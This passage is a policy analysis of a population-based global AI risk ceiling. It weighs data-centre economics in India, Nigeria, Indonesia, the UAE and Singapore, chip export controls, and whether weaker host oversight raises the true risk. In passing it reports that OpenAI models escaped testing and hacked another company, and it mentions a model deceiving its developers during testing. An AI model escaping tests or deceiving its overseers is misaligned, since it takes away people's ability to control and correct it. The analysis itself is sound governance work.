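*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compares the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The ten include India and the UAE but not Indonesia, Nigeria or Singapore. The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus the value of the site at the end, and discounts future money by about 6% a year. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

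| Change to an American site | Loss ($ million) | Share of a $10 billion value |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 | 8.8% |
| One-year delay | 543 | 5.4% |
| Six-month delay | 353 | 3.5% |
| Electricity at twice the price | 441 | 4.4% |
| No state tax incentives | 338 | 3.4% |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 | 1.7% |

A site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A delay postpones both that income and the bill for the chips, so a one-year delay costs far less than twelve months of revenue. The model groups money by calendar year, which slightly understates the cost of some delays and explains why a one-year delay costs less than twice as much as a six-month delay.

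The UAE comes first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because projects there start running soonest, about 22 months after approval, compared with 24 in the United States. India comes fifth, behind the UAE, the United States, Finland and Canada. A site that waits for a grid connection takes about 39 months in India and 30 in the United States.

Mumbai has the second-lowest construction costs of the world's major data centre hubs, after Shanghai, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, Rhodium Group's October 2026 report on India's AI ambitions. But computing equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the upfront cost of an AI data centre and costs about the same everywhere. Low wages and cheap land reduce only the rest, while slow construction delays income from the whole site. If India could build a year faster, it would rise to second place.

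The estimates for countries other than the United States are rough. For India's grid, Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mainly on two sites built by one company, Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai. They left out India's new tax holiday for foreign-owned data centres because its conditions were still unclear. In an optimistic case, it could lift India above the United States.

A 100-megawatt site is also too small for frontier training today. The largest data centres reached that size in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest was about ten times as big. Most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity, so a 1-gigawatt site would be worth roughly $100 billion, and a year's delay would cost about $5.4 billion.

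### When a full share outweighs ordinary costs

The model does not include a limit on risk, but its results allow a rough break-even calculation. With an extra year's delay, the United States falls behind India in the ranking, so an Indian site must be worth at most 5.4% less than an American one. A developer that expected the American risk share to stay full for a year or more would do better to build in India than to wait.

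For a 1-gigawatt site, India's disadvantage is less than $5.4 billion, or about $650 million a year if spread over twelve years at 6% interest. That is well below the $4 billion a year assumed in the earlier examples. If moving a 2% project to India involved no other costs and India charged nothing, the developer would pay at most about $325 million per percentage point of the ceiling to stay at home, instead of $2 billion.

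If the home country's risk share never had room again, the developer would lose the whole project by staying. Moving to even a very poor location would cost less. Simply adding the losses in the table for an 18-month delay, doubled electricity costs, lost tax incentives and tariffs on servers gives $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the site's value.

An American data centre could still run finished models for customers, so the developer would lose only the extra revenue that frontier work could have earned. But in the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, so frontier work would need to earn only a little over 3% more than ordinary hosting to make up for India's disadvantage.

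These figures apply to the owner of a data centre, who can rent it to anyone. A frontier developer probably loses more from a delay, because its rivals keep releasing better models. If two American competitors had filled the US share and kept training at home, a developer that spent more than three years building in India might never catch up.

Paying more does little to shorten some of these waits. In North America, large transformers, which connect a site to high-voltage lines, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. In India, a power line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land can add years.

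### India

Companies have committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres over the past year, according to Rhodium Group. The news agency ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) puts the commitments of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at $80.5 billion. Foreign cloud providers get a tax holiday until 2047, and state governments offer further concessions on land, power and duties.

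Existing capacity is much smaller. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) cites a government figure of about 1,575 megawatts for all of India's data centres, whatever their use. The ratings agency Crisil expects five times as much by March 2030, or nearly 8 gigawatts. Assuming every frontier project needed 1 gigawatt, the eight projects that India's risk share could cover at 2% each would need all of that capacity, while three projects at 5% each would need less than half.

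India generates enough electricity for frontier AI development. A 1-gigawatt data centre running all year would use less than 0.5% of what the country produced in 2023. Getting the power to the data centre is harder. Between April and June 2026, India wasted more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11% of the total, because the grid could not carry it. That much energy would run a 1-gigawatt data centre for about eleven months, although solar panels alone could not supply it at night. Surcharges and transmission fees also make electricity expensive for industry, even though generating it is cheap.

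A typical data centre project in India needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, and buying land is difficult throughout the country. Companies have already secured land for more than 10.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to the brokerage ICICI Securities, so a developer that bought or leased one of these sites could avoid some of the delay.

Rhodium Group finds that much of India's AI capacity is idle, despite subsidised prices, because local demand is weak. New data centres will therefore mainly serve foreign clients. That would suit a foreign developer looking for space, but even many unused chips may be of little help if they are spread over many small sites.

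### Indonesia and Nigeria

Indonesia and Nigeria could each cover one project at 2% of the ceiling, but neither has a data centre industry that could house it. In 2025, Indonesia's operating data centres had a few hundred megawatts of capacity, most of it near Jakarta. Nigeria's had roughly a hundred megawatts or less. One of Nigeria's largest planned sites, Kasi Cloud's campus in Lagos, is designed for 100 megawatts, a tenth of a frontier site's capacity.

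Indonesia has the better starting point for electricity. Java, where most Indonesians live, had more power stations than it needed in the early 2020s, so a large new customer might not have had to wait for one to be built. Most of that power came from coal, though, which would make it harder for companies with climate targets to meet them.

Nigeria's grid is a much bigger obstacle. In 2024 it typically delivered only 4 to 5 gigawatts to a country of more than 200 million people, and it collapsed about a dozen times. A 1-gigawatt data centre would take at least a fifth of that supply. A developer could generate power from gas on site instead, since Nigeria has the largest gas reserves in Africa. American developers do this too, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that most see it as a temporary measure until the grid connection is ready. In Nigeria, a developer might have to depend on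 it permanently. On-site gas generation works for sites of a few hundred megawatts, but contractors have little experience building it at gigawatt scale.

Cheap energy alone has not attracted data centres to poorer countries. In a World Bank paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because hardware makes up about 90% of them. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are average.

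Lokshin concludes that credible institutions matter more than electricity prices. Buyers want enforceable data rules and power contracts that the government will honour. Expensive finance is another barrier. If a local company's cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than that of a large Western cloud company, each hour of chip time costs about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

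An American developer that moved to Nigeria would avoid part of this problem. It could raise money at home, and it would be its own customer, so it would not need to persuade foreign buyers to trust a Nigerian supplier. But it would still have to trust the Nigerian government with a site worth tens of billions of dollars.

### The UAE and Singapore

The UAE can build quickly and pay for it, but its small population gives it almost no risk share. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, attributes nearly two-thirds of the world's disclosed investment in sovereign AI (AI capacity under national control) to the UAE and Japan.

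The UAE's largest AI project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Work on the $30 billion first gigawatt began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and the next month Iran's armed forces threatened the new campus. Officials now plan to spread most of it over several locations and are considering air defences and underground buildings, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

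Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a data centre in the UAE would be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States if the war were short, and 7.8% less if it were long. Even the larger loss is small compared with losing a whole project, so a developer with no room at home might accept the danger if the UAE had enough share to offer. But the model covers delays, shipping costs and insurance premiums, not the destruction of the site.

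Singapore has little land or power to spare, as well as a small risk share. Its government paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their energy use. In 2024 it announced room for at least 300 megawatts more, less than a third of the power a frontier site needs. Companies have therefore built across the border in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

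If risk were counted where training takes place, a data centre in Johor would use Malaysia's share. Johor has far more data centres than Batam, but Malaysia has only about 0.4% of the world's people, too few for even a 1% project. A data centre on Batam would use Indonesia's share, which could cover a 2% project. A developer could keep its staff in Singapore and train its models about 20 kilometres away on Batam, if Indonesia agreed and the island had enough electricity.

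### American control over chips

The most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so the US government can restrict where they go. The Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. The UAE has been in one of those groups since 2023, according to ChinaTalk's interview on export controls, *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

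The United States wants to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries or using them in foreign data centres. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have trained models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Trade data also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Singapore responded to the US rule by defending its reputation and began discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

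In the five newly listed countries, companies with headquarters in the United States do not need a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American developer could therefore still take chips to Batam without a licence, but a French or Indonesian developer would need permission from Washington to use Indonesia's own share.

India and Nigeria are not among the five. But the rule took effect within days of its announcement, while a data centre takes years to build. A developer could start building in a country with unrestricted access to chips and need a licence for them before the data centre was finished.

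Chip controls would also make China's unused share nearly useless to American developers. The United States already restricts sales of the best chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers cannot replace them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Only India and China would have shares large enough for a project that used 5% of the ceiling, so India would be the only realistic choice for an American developer planning one.

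Chinese developers would face the reverse problem, because American law could keep them out even if India were willing to host them on equal terms with American developers. Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to be keen to rent spare capacity in India, as long as American rules left remote access open. The November rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. China would have good reason to raise this restriction before signing an agreement on equal shares.

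### Weights, staff and permission to leave

Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets much of what the developer spent billions to create. During training, the weights are spread across the chips in the data centre, so the developer has to trust the technicians, the guards and often a landlord. Better security would cost little compared with the value of the project, but it would protect the weights less well against the host government, which could order local staff to cooperate or send its own people into the building.

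Skilled workers are scarce too. A large site needs grid engineers, construction managers and electricians, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of a shortage even in the United States. India has a large technology workforce, but its strength is in adapting AI for business customers. It has struggled to build frontier models from scratch, according to Rhodium Group, so a developer moving there would probably bring most of its researchers or keep them in its home country.

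The home government could also forbid the move, as China did when it ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal. The United States could stop an American developer just by blocking chip exports, but whether it would do so depends partly on the destination. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States cannot build all the AI infrastructure it needs at home and should work with other democracies, including India. Under equal shares, the US government would also have to weigh an American project in India against having no project at all.

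A developer might try to move even if it expected a refusal. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site in India would be worth $95 billion to it, and it would lose $10 billion on construction if a government blocked the project before the chips arrived. If q is the probability of a block, the attempt is worthwhile when

95 × (1 − q) > 10 × q

which holds for any q below about 90%. The $10 billion is an assumption, but the loss would probably be small compared with the value of the site, because developers usually receive the chips near the end of construction. Uncertain permission might therefore not prevent developers from building abroad. It could leave host countries with empty data centres.

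### Hosting the building or the work

In June 2026, Meta agreed to lease a 168-megawatt data centre in Jamnagar, in western India, from the Indian company Reliance Industries. Reliance will build and run the site, and Meta will pay for all the power and water. The deal includes an option to expand (Constantin 2026, *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*). Under a place-of-training rule, the site would use some of India's risk share if Meta trained or tested a frontier model there, but not if Meta only ran finished models for its customers.

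India could therefore become one of the world's largest data centre markets and still leave most of its risk share unused. It could also host frontier training without having much say in it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activities that belong to a country's companies and activities on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location is enough to give a government control.

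A host country gets some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it can tax the operator, require local partners and encourage the transfer of skills. A company that has billions of dollars invested in the country is also easier to inspect than one that serves it from abroad. But the site still depends on foreign chips and updates.

### What India would gain

India's federal government has given up much of the tax. Its tax holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, which suggests savings of over $5 billion for a 1-gigawatt site. American companies would still owe any US tax on their worldwide profits, so some of the money India waives might go to the US Treasury.

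Indian states have promised their voters jobs. Rhodium Group judges that data centres cannot provide these jobs, though the states' incentives depend on them. Jobs are a sensitive subject in India, and many states are short of money. Rhodium Group expects local opposition to grow as long as the data centres mainly serve foreigners, and thinks the states are more likely than the federal government to change their terms.

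Data centres also draw complaints about their use of land, water and power. ANI's report projects that their water use will more than double by 2030. Developers can pay to fix some of these problems. The Jamnagar site, for example, will use desalinated seawater for cooling, which protects local water supplies but does not create many permanent jobs.

A project would bring India few jobs and little tax, so India should charge nearly as much to host it as it could get by selling the same share. The tax holiday makes sense while India has to make up for slow construction, but a developer would not need one if its home country had used up its share and it had nowhere else to train.

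India's bargaining position would depend on the size of the projects. American developers would have almost no alternative to India if each project took up 5% of the ceiling, but at 1% India would have to compete with countries such as Japan and Germany, which offer more reliable electricity.

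## Whether the move would put frontier AI under weaker oversight

Equal shares could make the world less safe even if every country stayed within its share. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A country with an unused share attracts developers.
2. The countries with unused shares oversee AI less well than the countries that developers would leave.
3. The host state's oversight affects how likely a project is to cause a catastrophe.
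4. The accounts kept under the agreement would not register the increase.

If all four are true, moving projects from the United States to India would raise the real risk while the recorded total stayed the same or fell. If only the last is false, each project would still become riskier, but the agreement would count the extra risk against India's share.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

AI companies have often warned that regulation could drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He was talking about selling products in Europe, not where OpenAI trained its models, and two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but the reason it gave was an energy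 shortage.

Companies practise regulatory arbitrage when they exploit differences between jurisdictions' rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) interprets a submission by OpenAI to the White House as a warning that such arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. But in that submission, OpenAI (2025) argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" when American states pass their own AI laws, because those laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI was worried about losing ground to competitors already in China and did not predict that American developers would move there. It came closer to Abiri's reading a month later, when it listed regulatory clarity and ease of compliance among the factors that decide where companies train models in a submission to the British government.

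Abiri thinks such warnings exaggerate the cost of regulation, and attributes the European technology industry's lag behind America's mostly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. Much of the evidence comes from other industries, such as finance and cars. Abiri also cites a survey of investors as evidence about AI rules, but its questions were about digital assets. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive. Still, nobody has shown that a leading American developer moved its training abroad to escape safety rules.

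Some developers have asked for stricter rules. In August 2026, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked another company, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic told California's governor that judges should have the power to stop dangerous models at the state's request (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, 2026). Companies may make such requests to repair their reputations, and rules that also bind their competitors put them at less of a disadvantage. Still, a company looking for the weakest regulator would be unlikely to ask for its current one to be strengthened.

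Anthropic had a stronger reason to leave the United States in early 2026, when the US defence secretary said he would bar it from military contracts. Some Europeans suggested inviting the company to Europe, but Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this was unrealistic. Anthropic had about a million chips coming into use at a single Amazon project, while Europe's entire public supercomputing network had about 57,000. The company also needed American investors for a planned stock market listing.

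The US government could stop a company that tried to leave. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that moving chips out of the country counts as an export, even if the company keeps them. The president could also use emergency economic powers to freeze the company's money and block the transfer of its model weights, without asking Congress. The essay concludes that threats to relocate give companies little leverage.

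These obstacles apply to a company trying to escape American control. A developer that leased a data centre in India but kept its headquarters in California would still be under that control, and a US government that had used up its risk share might prefer a project in India to none. The closest precedent is the Chinese developers who, as The Straits Times reported, trained models in Malaysia and Thailand. They went abroad for chips they could not get at home, much as a developer would go abroad if its own country had no share left. So unused shares would probably attract developers if both governments agreed, even though weak oversight by itself has attracted few. The evidence on pollution havens similarly shows that modest differences in rules moved little industry.

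### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Most of the countries in the next table have no law written for frontier AI, so their entries list the general laws a regulator would have to rely on.

| | Binding safety duties for frontier developers | Power to inspect or stop | Technical body | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | None; voluntary guidelines | Can block online services | AI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions | Cyber incidents within 6 hours |
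| Indonesia | None; ethics guidance | Can block online services | No dedicated testing body | Personal data breaches within 3 days |
| Nigeria | None; national strategy | Can investigate and fine under data and consumer law | Research centre, no dedicated testing body | Personal data breaches within 72 hours |
| UAE | None; voluntary principles | No specific power, but wide informal control | State-backed research institutes | No specific duty for AI |
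| Singapore | None; voluntary frameworks | Can investigate serious cyber incidents | AI Safety Institute | Cyber incidents in critical systems |
| California | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce catastrophic risk | Can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Emergency services office receives reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar to California; Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028 | Can seek fines | New office in New York's financial regulator; Illinois's emergency agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
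| US federal government | None; voluntary testing | Can use export controls | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No general duty |
| European Union | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Can demand documents, test models and order their withdrawal from the market | AI Office, with more than 100 staff | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The American states have converged. New York first passed a tougher law, then amended it in March 2026 to match California's on most points, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, notes that New York dropped mandatory outside evaluations and whistleblower protection in the process. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on disclosure, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois reporting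 deadline in the table comes from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which describes the law as enacted, but CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days.

State laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By CSIS's count, Epoch AI's public list in May 2026 had three such models and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold of 10^25. No state can order a developer to halt a training run. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it and no later state bill revived the requirement.

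The federal government tests models before release only if the developer agrees, and five leading companies have agreed. Its export controls are much stronger, and on 12 June 2026 it used them to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. That was an emergency measure and involved no routine inspection of how Anthropic trained the models.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The strongest order it can give is to remove a model from the European market, but it cannot stop a developer from training the model elsewhere.

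India's government chose in November 2025 to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidelines for AI. Its six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents is stricter than any American one and covers attacks on AI systems, but a model deceiving its developers during testing might not count as a cyber incident. Indonesia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 over sexualised fake images, which showed it was willing to act, but blocking a website doesn't affect a model still in training. Nigeria's consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024, so a government without an AI law can still act against a large technology company.

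GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, lists the UAE among the countries that have published frameworks for frontier risk. The Emirati framework it describes comes from G42, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, which promises to apply more scrutiny as its models become more capable. The framework is a company policy, comparable to the safety policies of American developers, and gives no outside regulator any power.

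On paper, India, Indonesia and Nigeria oversee frontier AI less well than California or the EU do. They trail the United States mostly in reporting and technical knowledge. American officials would learn more about a project than Indian officials would, but neither group has an ordinary legal power to stop a training run that looks dangerous.

### Population does not bring expertise

The scheme divides the risk ceiling by population, regardless of how well each country can supervise AI development. Singapore has a safety institute and a capable civil service but would get only 0.07% of the ceiling. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the best-staffed government testing bodies in the world, but the country would get about 0.8%, too little for a project that needs even 1%. Nigeria's share would be more than three times the United Kingdom's.

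There are exceptions. Germany, which is under the EU's rules, could host one project at 1%, and a pooled EU share could cover one at 5%. Vietnam, which also qualifies at 1%, passed an AI law in December 2025. China has the second-largest share and has regulated generative AI since 2023. Its regulators held back a Baidu chatbot for about six months while they assessed it, according to a study that Abiri cites. But the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public and deal largely with political content, so they may not cover the dangers of a model that a company uses only internally.

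A large population gives a government one reason to be careful. If a catastrophe harmed everyone equally, people in India would suffer 17.8% of the damage and people in the UAE 0.14%. A purely self-interested Indian government should therefore be willing to spend about 127 times as much as an Emirati one to prevent it. Neither would spend enough, since most of the victims would live elsewhere. A government may also not understand the danger. But small hubs, which equal shares would exclude, have the weakest incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

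A move from the UAE to India might improve oversight for a second reason. The chairman of G42 is also the UAE's national security adviser, so a regulator trying to stop a G42 project would have to challenge one of the most powerful people in the state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments make AI accidents more likely because they suppress dissent and their officials hesitate to report bad news, as at Chernobyl. They also found that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, which helps explain why the UAE builds so quickly. The same control would let officials overrule cautious engineers.

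In India, opposition parties, journalists and courts can challenge a government's decision, and a 2005 law lets citizens request official records. These protections work better after something has gone wrong than before. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, although India was a democracy and a local journalist had published warnings about the plant. Accountability can help prevent an irreversible catastrophe only by making officials more careful or letting someone raise the alarm in time. India would probably still be the better of the two hosts in this respect, but it would need people who could recognise a dangerous project.

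### How much depends on the host

An American developer that trained in India would still be subject to its other regulators. According to KPMG, the state laws apply to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly within the state. If researchers in California directed the training remotely, California could make a good case that the developer still had to publish its safety framework and report serious incidents. The US government could also attach safety conditions to the export of the chips.

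The developer would also still have to follow the rules of the countries where it sells its models. A company that wants European customers must meet the EU's requirements wherever it trains, and losing that market would be expensive. This pressure works best close to release. During training and internal use, when the model has no customers, the EU has far less reason to know what the company is doing and no product to withdraw from the market.

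The developer would also bring its own methods and most of its senior staff. Weak local inspection matters less if those methods are good, but they may not be. In a 2025 index cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological terrorism.

Home-state law can also protect foreigners less than they expected. An American company, Union Carbide, owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the Bhopal plant. When victims sued in New York, the court sent their claims to India, and the Indian government settled them for $470 million in 1989. If an American AI project moved to India and its risk counted against India's share, American officials would have another reason to leave oversight to India, because the project would no longer use any of the American share.

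Some tasks would fall mainly to India in any case. Its police would have to protect the building, and its officials could most easily inspect it unannounced or cut off its power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide the computing to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations a developer must carry out, though less than the developer's home country. Leicht adds that a host can threaten to shut down a data centre if the company breaks its promises. If India had a competent regulator, two governments might be able to stop a project there instead of one.

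The US and Indian governments could also weaken each other's oversight. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using certain models. If it did the same with a model trained in India, it might lock Indian inspectors out of the system they were supposed to inspect. Or each government might assume the other was checking, as Britain and Spain did with the fishing boat *Shark*.

Expert opinion gives a very rough idea of how much oversight matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave five of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. They gave 18 kinds more than a 10% chance if governments and companies continued their existing practices. For dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or help design weapons, they estimated a 21.5% chance without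 new safeguards and more than 10% with them. Leaving out the safeguards would therefore multiply that risk by less than 2.2.

These opinions are about the whole world, and the safeguards include many measures that a developer would take in any country. Losing only India's inspections would probably make less difference than losing all the safeguards. But the experts were not considering a host that helped a developer hide its problems. The host's oversight probably affects the risk, but weak oversight would matter much less for a well-run company under pressure from its home country than for a careless company.

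### When fewer projects create more risk

Equal shares would reduce the number of projects if each were large, and this could make up for weaker oversight. Suppose n projects of equal risk r become m projects, each k times as risky as before. Total risk goes from n × r to m × k × r, so it falls only if

k < n/m

If there are ten projects, each using 5% of the global ceiling, only six of that size fit within national shares, three in India and three in China. Cutting the number to six lowers total risk only if weaker oversight multiplies the risk of each remaining project by less than 10/6, or about 1.67. Total risk would still fall if each became 50% riskier, but it would rise if each became twice as risky.

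The condition is too strict if some projects stay where they were. Suppose the three in China were already there and do not change, while the three in India came from the United States. With q projects moving, total risk falls if

k < 1 + (n − m)/q

which here gives 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33. The table shows both cases, with all figures as percentages of the ceiling. Before the agreement the total was 50%. Every figure in the example is an assumption.

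| Risk of each affected project, compared with before | Recorded total | True total if all six are affected | True total if only the three in India are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 2 times | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 times | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 times | 30% | 120% | 75% |

The regulator in this example records every project at a standard 5% of the ceiling, so the recorded total stays at 30%. If each project actually carried three times that risk, the six projects would create 90% of the ceiling. Governments would believe they had cut the danger by two-fifths when it had risen by four-fifths. If each project carried four times the recorded risk, the world would exceed the ceiling without any country appearing to exceed its share.

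With accurate measurement, this could not happen. A project that used 15% of the ceiling would use most of India's 17.8% share and leave no room for a second project of that size. China could also host only one, so the two countries together would use 30% of the ceiling. The fourth premise therefore determines whether weaker oversight makes the world more dangerous or mainly reduces the number of projects.

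If weaker oversight made a project three times as risky, a regulator that counts compute or uses a standard risk figure certainly wouldn't detect the difference. One that estimates each project's risk would have a better chance, but a threefold difference is small beside the uncertainty in such estimates, which could easily span a factor of a hundred. Near misses are among the few facts that could correct an estimate, but officials hear about fewer of them under weak oversight, where companies have no duty to report them. The host country, which would often write the estimate, might also prefer a low one.

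Other countries could object, and would have strong reasons to because they would share the harm. But they would first need to know what was happening inside an Indian data centre. Outsiders took about five years to expose China's renewed emissions of CFC-11, even though they could measure the gas from across the sea.

The benefit of fewer projects also disappears when projects are small. If each project takes up 2% of the ceiling, the world has room for 23, so all ten could continue, some in new countries. Then n and m are equal, and any weakening of oversight raises the total.

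The outcome could go either way on these numbers. The experts' answers on dangerous capabilities imply a multiplier below 2.2, an upper bound that exceeds the limit of 1.67 but not 2.33. The reduction from ten to six would probably outweigh the weaker supervision if large projects moved only to India and took most of their safeguards with them, but nothing would offset the weaker supervision if projects were small.

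### Competition between hosts

Oversight might also weaken after the agreement began. Countries competing for a project could keep offering lighter inspection than each other, until they had weaker rules than any of them would have chosen alone. Abiri describes a similar contest between countries that already lead in AI. China dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI in 2023, and Britain delayed an AI bill partly out of concern that it would scare off investment. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competition among developers and states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities.

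Recent experience in US states is mixed. New York weakened its frontier AI law to match California's, but Illinois then required independent audits, which neither New York nor California required. All three states knew that developers would want to operate there anyway, but a new host country could not assume this.

When projects are large, India's strong bargaining position would also let it insist on strict supervision. The project in the earlier example earned $6 billion a year and cost an extra $4 billion to run abroad, so the developer could pay up to $2 billion a year in fees and safety costs before abandoning it. But if each project needed only 1% of the world's allowed risk, 19 countries could host it, and the developer could choose whichever asked for least.

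Inspection would cost little compared with delay. If a country needs 250 specialists for each project, at $200,000 a year each, inspection would cost $50 million a year, or 0.25% of the $20 billion in value that the project was assumed to add each year. Estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply that a three-month wait would cost the owner of a 1-gigawatt data centre about $1.8 billion. Hosts would therefore have more reason to compete on quick approval than on the number of inspectors, and they might speed up approval by leaving out the safety review.

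More staff can shorten a review without weakening it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing new medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration. Abiri reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months in the period up to 2022, while the number of approvals rose. Special fast tracks for some drugs account for part of the improvement. Similarly, one of the three American state laws on AI makes large developers pay for its administration, according to KPMG.

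Three projects each paying $50 million a year would give India $150 million for supervision, enough for 750 specialists on the same assumptions. That would be several times the staff of the EU's AI Office, and the specialists would learn from working with frontier projects every day, so hosting could turn a country with little expertise into one with a great deal. It could also make the regulator dependent on the companies it supervised, because closing one project would cut the regulator's budget by a third.

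The money might arrive too late for the first project. A new data centre in India takes about three years to connect to the grid, which would leave time to hire and train inspectors if the developer paid from the day of approval. But a developer that rented an existing site could begin within months, before India had anyone qualified to inspect it.

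## Conditions under which a country could use its share

An agreement could let developers move to countries with unused shares and still set conditions on how those countries use them. The five possible rules below could be combined. The example is again an American developer whose project uses 2% of the global ceiling. Two other projects of that size leave only 0.2% of the ceiling free within the US share, so the developer considers India first and then Nigeria. Every surcharge, split and price below is an assumption.

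### An outside assessment of the host's regulator

Under this rule, every country would own its share from the start but could host a project only after outside assessors had approved its regulator. The assessors would check whether the regulator could legally enter a site and halt a training run, had staff who understood the test results, and was independent of the ministry trying to attract the developer.

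Nuclear exporters already attach conditions to what they supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets its members supply reactors and fuel to countries it does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states only if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect what they supply. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

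In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full inspections, although India kept its weapons and offered only 14 of its 22 reactors for inspection. The United States had requested the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and a customer. An AI assessment could fail for the same reason. If projects were so large that only India and China had big enough risk shares to host one, American officials would have a strong reason to press the assessors to pass India.

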